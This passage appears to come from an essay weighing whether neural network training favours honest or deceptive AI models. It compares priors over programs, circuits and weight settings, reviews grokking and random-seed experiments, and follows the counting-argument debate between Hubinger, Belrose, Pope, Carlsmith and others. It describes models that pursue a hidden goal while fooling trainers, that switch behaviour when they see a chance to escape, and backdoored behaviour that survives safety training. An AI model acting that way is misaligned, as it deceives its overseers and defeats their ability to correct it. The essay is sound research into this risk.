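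Even the basic effect is sensitive to details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment and prevent it from returning, but the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, harmful advice could misalign the model again. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalise so broadly.

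### Description length during grokking

In grokking, a network can fit the training data by memorising the examples or by learning a general rule. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, trained small Transformers on arithmetic modulo 113. For multiplication, they used 20% of the 12,769 possible equations, or about 2,550. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits to store, so a table of the answers takes about 17,400 bits. A program that multiplies and takes the remainder could easily be under 1,000 bits. A prior on program length would therefore favour the rule over the table by a factor of more than 2^16,000.

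The number of weights in a network stays the same throughout training, so it cannot show which solution the network has learned. The norm of the weights is also unreliable, because a network whose weights are all 10 has ten times the norm of one whose weights are all 1 but takes hardly any more bits to describe. Compressing the raw weights does not help much either, because most of the compressed data is random detail left over from initialization and training.

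DeMoss and colleagues removed this detail before compressing the network. They replaced weight matrices with simpler approximations and rounded the numbers, keeping the change in training loss below a fixed limit. They searched for the settings that gave the smallest file, which was 30 to 40 times smaller than with naive compression. In networks trained with regularization (penalties or noise that discourage complicated weights), the compressed size rose as the network memorised the examples and fell as it began to answer new ones correctly. Without regularization, the size stayed high and the networks never generalised.

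The regularized networks end up at the short solution a program-length prior predicts, but only after passing through a much longer one. The unregularized networks do not end up there, even though the same short rule was available to them. In this case, the preference for short descriptions therefore seems to depend on the regularization rather than on gradient descent alone. Part of the fall in size may also result from the experiment's design, because the regularization penalized complicated matrices and the compression method exploited simple ones. The compressed networks were still too large to give a nonvacuous bound on test error, so the measurements show how description length changed but not that training came close to the shortest program.

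Hubinger cites grokking as evidence for low path dependence, since the network reaches the exact algorithm whatever it learned first. In the unregularized runs, however, the network never leaves the solution it learned first, which limits this argument.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

A random seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or both. In the cue experiment, the networks picked colour with all ten seeds, but in other tests the result varies with the seed.

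Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained Transformers to turn statements into questions. In the training examples, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main one. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct question starts with "Does", but moving the first auxiliary puts "Doesn't" at the front. None of 50 models trained from different random seeds on the question examples alone learned the correct rule. Most did when the training data also included a second task, copying statements, and all of those statements had a clause between the subject and its verb. The question examples were the same in both cases.

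Minimum description length can explain this if the two tasks share machinery. Suppose the first-verb rule takes 20 bits, and the main-verb rule takes 10 bits plus 500 for working out the sentence's structure. If the network trains only on questions, the first-verb rule is 490 bits shorter. If the network needs the sentence structure anyway to predict the copied statements, the main-verb rule adds 10 fewer bits than the first-verb rule. Hubinger's argument about deceptive models similarly assumes that training on a demanding task has already produced the planner and world model.

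When Qin and colleagues mixed in some simpler statements, results varied by seed. Every run that settled ended at either 100% or 0% on the sentences that separate the rules. Other runs kept switching back and forth, though their accuracy on ordinary test data stayed perfect. A prior that gave the two rules similar weight could also produce this split.

Some differences between seeds are noise from a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT, an early Google language model, 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, the standard deviation in test error was 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation in true error, meaning error on the whole test distribution, was only 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so little of its variation came from the limited test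 set.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Accuracy on ordinary examples ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On examples that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%, which noise could not explain. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the runs that used grammar and those that mostly matched words lay in separate basins. If so, gradient descent would be unlikely to move a network from one group to the other late in training.

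*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small Transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. The runs differed only in their seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples in which all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed.

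They traced much of the variation to the networks' internal maps of the cities. When they trained two poor networks to imitate the internal activations of a good one, the poor networks' accuracy on mixed examples rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good network's outputs instead left their accuracy near 7%. A prior that weights only input–output functions on the pretraining data would not capture this difference, because networks with nearly the same outputs later generalised differently.

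Yang and Park also changed the order of the data. They pretrained some networks without any statements relating the Americas to the rest of the world, then added such statements. None of 25 runs reached 20.5% accuracy, their threshold for generalisation, compared with 62 of the 278 networks that saw these statements alongside the others from the start. This is stronger evidence for path dependence than differences between seeds alone. However, a longer second stage might have merged the two maps, and the networks were small and the data artificial. Copying internal activations also improved generalisation in two language models with 160 million and 410 million weights, but that experiment did not test the order of the data.

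### Testing length against run time

None of these experiments includes a deceptive solution, and none measures both the complexity and the run time of the solutions it compares. Both matter because the derived-goal program is shorter but slower than the honest one. In the cue experiment, colour is probably both the shortest rule and the fastest, so the result doesn't show how training would weigh shortness against speed. Modular arithmetic comes closer to testing this, since a lookup table is long but quick to use, while the rule is short but needs more calculation. But in a standard network, the slower solution has no disadvantage unless it needs more layers than the network has.

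Language models that write out their reasoning could provide a better test, because trainers can penalise the length of that reasoning. Researchers could give such a model a task with two solutions, one short to describe but slow to run and the other longer but faster, and find the penalty at which training switches from the slow solution to the fast one. Adding a deceptive solution would be harder, because researchers would also need an input that exposes it.

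## Why the same question gets opposite answers

The priors described so far disagree about which of the four programs training would produce. All four fit the training data, so each result below comes from the prior and the assumptions needed to apply it.

| Prior | Winner | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Program length (Solomonoff) | Derived-goal, by 180 bits | Working out the task needs no instructions of its own |
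| Minimum description length | Derived-goal, if the code measures program length | The code has no short name for the trained goal |
| Length plus the logarithm of run time | Derived-goal, by 178 bits | Doubling the run time adds one bit |
| Length plus a fixed price per step | Stored-goal, between 0.00006 and about 1,000 bits per step | The model works out the task afresh on every run |
| Circuit size | Stored-goal, by 2,999,820 gates | Each stored bit and each step takes one gate |
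| Circuit depth | Lookup table | Steps happen one after another |
| Program length with a cap on steps | Stored-goal at 2,000,000 steps, derived-goal at 5,000,000 | The lookup table doesn't fit in the network |
| Volume in weight space | Unknown | – |
| Gaussian process or neural tangent kernel | Unknown | – |
| Compressed size, in a bound on test error | None | – |

Determining which program occupies more volume in weight space requires knowing how many weights must hold precise values for a network to carry out each one. This number can't be inferred from program length, and nobody knows, even roughly, how many extra weights deceptive reasoning would take.

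A kernel assigns probabilities to patterns of answers, regardless of which programs produce them. The stored-goal and derived-goal programs give different answers only after training ends. Comparing them with a kernel would require a description of the inputs they receive then and of how similar those inputs are to the training data, but the example includes neither.

A compression bound has no winner because it doesn't predict which solution training picks.

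Most of the disagreement comes from four choices. The next table starts from the Solomonoff prior, which favors the derived-goal program, and changes one choice at a time.

| Choice | Change | When the honest program wins instead |
|---|---|---|
| What the prior weights | Circuits instead of programs | The deceptive reasoning takes more than 180 extra gates |
| What extra computation costs | A fixed price per step | The price is above 0.00006 bits (and below about 1,000) |
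| Whether size is fixed | A cap on the number of steps | The cap is at least 1,000,000 and below 4,000,000 |
| Which parts the models share | The deceptive program needs extra instructions to work out the task | Those instructions take more than 180 bits |

All four choices came up in a dispute that began in February 2024, when Belrose and Pope published *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to the argument that training will probably produce a deceptive model because far more goals would lead a model to deceive its trainers than to be honest. They put the chance of deceptive models arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

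### Counting functions or counting programs

Belrose and Pope argue that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network trained to add two numbers of up to four digits, a task on which trained networks do generalise. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set had 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions answer all 992 correctly, and almost none of them add correctly on the remaining pairs. If all these functions were equally likely, the trained network would solve about one in 20,000 new problems.

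Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks that got nearly every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. These networks were often close in weight space to networks found by SGD that generalized well.

Hubinger replied that the count should be of parameterisations, meaning the different programs or weight settings that compute each function. Suppose every program fills a memory of 50,000 bits, and a rule for addition takes 500. The other 49,500 bits can have any values, so 2^49,500 settings of the memory contain the rule. A table of the 992 training answers takes about 14,200 bits and leaves about 35,800 free. Those free bits can specify many different answers to new problems, which is why so many functions fit the data. But the rule still appears in about 2^13,700 times as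 many settings as the table does.

Counting programs instead of functions therefore predicts that the network will learn to add. The derived-goal program leaves 180 more bits free than the stored-goal program, so the same count favours it by a factor of 2^180. So the addition example refutes a uniform count over functions, but not the argument from program length.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, later described counting and simplicity as two ways of looking at the same thing. A program that contains only "the goal is", and takes its goal from whatever bits happen to follow, is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Since those bits could spell out any of many goals, one can describe the result as a large number of possible goals or as a short program.

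Real networks have weights, though, and counting weight settings may give a different result. One of the essay's authors answered Hubinger that "more weight settings are deceptive than honest" is an empirical claim that could easily be false. Hubinger agreed that nobody understands weight space well enough to count effectively. The author suggested using the Gaussian process prior or the neural tangent kernel. Hubinger liked the idea but thought it would be hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties.

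Part of the dispute was about what Hubinger had originally claimed. In his talk, he said there is only one way to be Jesus, the honest model in his analogy. A critic pointed out that this can't be true of weight settings, since many different settings compute the same function. Hubinger replied that he had been giving a high-level explanation and had never thought functions were the right thing to count.

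Belrose and Pope also parody the argument from simplicity. Outside the training set, an overfitted network could give the same answer to everything, which is simpler than giving correct answers. By the argument's reasoning, SGD should prefer overfitting. Carlsmith doubts that fitting the training data and then switching to a constant answer is simple. In the addition example, such a program would have to recognise the 992 training problems among 100 million pairs. If the problems were chosen at random, listing them alone would take about 18,000 bits, far more than a rule for addition needs. The derived-goal program needs no such list, so the parody doesn't refute the argument that the derived-goal program is short.

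### The price of deceptive reasoning

Byrnes also distinguished intuitions based on the Solomonoff prior from those based on a speed prior. A speed prior disfavors a model that has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. He accepted that this is some evidence against deception but thought it might be infinitesimal. A reviewer who had rated the essay highly lowered the rating because of Byrnes's comment, explaining that they had implicitly assumed deep networks behave more like a speed prior.

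Whether the evidence is infinitesimal depends on how heavily the prior penalizes computation. Even the two-bit disadvantage that the logarithmic penalty gives the deceptive program can matter if the programs are nearly the same length. In Kirk's version of the pointer objection, the honest program is only five bits longer, so the penalty would reduce the deceptive program's lead to three bits. If the honest program were only one bit longer, the penalty would put the honest program ahead.

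Hubinger offered some experimental evidence that training doesn't remove deceptive reasoning. He and his colleagues trained language models to show a hidden behaviour only when a trigger appeared, then gave them safety training. The hidden behaviour tended to disappear in small models but survived in large ones. In models that wrote out their reasoning, the deceptive reasoning survived too. A critic objected that the researchers had put the behaviour there on purpose. The experiments show that later training can fail to remove deception, but an inductive bias too weak to remove an existing behaviour could still be strong enough to stop it from developing.

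### Do program and circuit priors apply to networks of fixed size?

The same author made a broader objection to Hubinger's approach. Deep learning adjusts the weights of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and run time are fixed. It doesn't search through programs or circuits of different lengths. The author therefore concluded that Solomonoff induction, speed priors and circuit priors are "inapplicable". Hubinger replied that restricting the mathematics to algorithms of a fixed size is trivially easy, and the author asked for an example.

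In the 50,000-bit memory, for example, every program has the same total length, but functions that can be written as short programs still appear more often because they leave more bits free to take any value.

A similar argument applies to circuits. Consider all circuits with exactly 10 million gates, and suppose for simplicity that each gate has two possible settings. In the running example, the stored-goal program needs 1,000,200 gates and leaves 8,999,800 spare. The derived-goal program needs 4,000,020 and leaves 5,999,980 spare. If the gates in use take no input from the spare ones, the spare gates can have any settings without affecting the output. The honest, stored-goal program then appears in 2^2,999,820 times as many circuits as the derived-goal program, even though all the circuits are the same size.

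So a fixed size does not rule out a preference for short programs or small circuits, because a solution that uses fewer parts leaves more of them free to vary and can therefore be implemented in more ways. Whether real networks have this preference depends on how many of their weights are free in practice, and on whether SGD finds each solution in proportion to the number of weight settings that produce it.

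The objection is stronger against a penalty on run time, which can't distinguish between solutions unless the model can vary how long it runs, for example by writing out its reasoning.

Program length is an intermediate case. In a fully connected network, each weight is used in one multiplication per pass, so 3,000,000 extra multiplications would need 3,000,000 extra weights. A circuit prior therefore models a single pass better than a program prior does. Program length matters more when a network runs repeatedly on its own output, because it can then reuse the same weights.

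Belrose and Pope base their own case against deception on two properties of networks. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning difficult. They also note that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, while a deceptive model must change its behaviour sharply when it sees subtle signs that it could escape.

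The first argument works like a low cap on sequential steps, so its strength depends on how many steps deceptive reasoning needs. The second resembles the kernel argument against the check-and-switch program, and it has the same weakness if the network has learned features that make those signs prominent.

### What the two models share

The scores for program length and circuit size both rest on the assumption that the honest and deceptive programs use the same planner and world model. If they also share the procedure for working out what the trained task is, then in the earlier figures for this case, the honest program is five bits longer but takes 10,000 fewer steps because it doesn't have to work out why to do the task.

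| | Lead when the honest program stores the trained goal | Lead when both work out the task |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | Deceptive, by 180 bits | Deceptive, by 5 bits |
| Circuit size | Honest, by 2,999,820 gates | Honest, by 9,995 gates |

Sharing the procedure makes both leads much smaller but reverses neither. The deceptive program would have the smaller circuit only if working out why to do the task took fewer than five extra gates.

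Belrose and Pope question whether a trained model would have a separate goal. They reject the idea of a "goal slot" whose contents one could replace without affecting the rest of the model. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that such a separation uses extra capacity, because the model must keep information that is useless for its current goal but might be useful for another. A model trained for one set of tasks can save capacity by specialising. If this is right, one can't compare an honest and a deceptive model by counting the bits in their goals, because changing the goal would mean changing much of the planner and world model too.

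They add that even a system's explicit internal objective may be a poor guide to what it does. They imagine a hospital planning system that generates several plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system might pick one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, because that plan gets an unusually low rating. It would probably not blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, even though that would prevent lawsuits. The example shows that a system can search hard for a good score without pursuing a goal broadly and competently. But the imagined system has no planner that reasons about the world beyond the classifier's ratings, and Hubinger assumes such a planner in his argument.

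Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do seem to explain some human behaviour. A person may buy a plane ticket because they want to go to New York and know that the ticket will get them there. If a model reasons this way, it has goals in the sense that arguments about deception require, even if they aren't stored in a separate part of the model. If he is right, a model could be deceptive, but the program-length argument also requires the rest of the model to stay about the same size when the goal changes.

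Byrnes also defended the shared planner by arguing that the question concerns a model powerful enough to plan a long deception. Most networks can't do this, but he argued that once we assume training has produced the ability, it doesn't matter how unlikely it was beforehand. He applied the same reasoning to the agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. The reviewer had noted that moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem, although countless strange rules would also have fit those episodes. Byrnes answered that this agent was nowhere near capable of deceiving its trainers.

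### Arguing without a definite prior

The principle of indifference assigns every possibility the same probability. Belrose and Pope reject it, partly because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. They cite Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole disc. Each method spreads probability evenly, but over different things. Counting functions, programs or weight settings can give different answers for the same reason.

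Belrose and Pope also discuss a narrower principle from the philosopher Michael Huemer, which allows indifference only over the variables that explain the others. If a model's goals explain its behaviour, one could be indifferent over goals but not over behaviour, and the parody argument about overfitting would fail. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's principle, and they think "goals" are mostly a way of describing patterns of behaviour.

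Carlsmith replied that his preferred argument never relied on strict indifference. He argues that many goals could motivate deception and knows of no strong reason to think that SGD favours honest ones, so he thinks deception deserves substantial weight. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Strict indifference between the restaurants gives a 91% chance that Bob ate Chinese food, but Carlsmith claims only that the chance is hefty. Learning that Bob had earlier played golf in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses would show that counting can mislead, but it would reveal little about what he likes to eat.

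Belrose and Pope had anticipated this version and rejected it, because it still spreads probability over "ways" of becoming deceptive that nobody has defined. Assigning probabilities to the priors themselves avoids this problem. Suppose there is a 30% chance that training follows program length and a 70% chance that it follows circuit size. In the running example, the program-length prior gives nearly all its weight to a deceptive program, and the circuit-size prior gives nearly all its weight to a non-deceptive one, so the overall chance of a deceptive model is about 30%. That figure depends on how likely each prior is to describe training, and the number of possible goals barely affects it.

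The absence of overfitting doesn't help much in choosing between these two priors, because both favour a compact rule for addition over a lookup table. Carlsmith similarly argued that SGD's success at generalising might reveal a bias that also works against deceptive models, but that someone would have to say what the bias is. A bias towards simplicity might favour deceptive models.

### Selection and rare outcomes

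A more recent criticism, Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares arguments that count possible minds to a creationist argument that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. The creationist argument calculates the chance of a protein appearing all at once and ignores the small steps that natural selection can preserve. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% similar, so evolution could produce one by modifying the other. Similarly, AI developers start from existing systems and human data instead of drawing a mind at random.

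This is a good reply to anyone who treats every possible mind as equally likely, but the priors in the table already give different solutions very different weights and cover only solutions that fit the training data. Small steps don't necessarily favour honesty either, because if an honest and a deceptive model share nearly all their machinery, a fairly small change might turn one into the other.

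In an online discussion in May 2026, one participant argued that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of possible AI systems. Another replied that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences for animals at least as intelligent as mice would produce legs, yet it is not hard for a selection process to favour legs. The second participant still thought such counts provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the less they reflect how developers train models.

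Legs can help an animal survive, so selection can act on them directly. Training can't select for honesty through the score in the same way because, by assumption, a fully deceptive model scores as well as an honest one. Training could still favor honesty indirectly, for example if an honest goal formed while the model was too weak to deceive anyone and then persisted.
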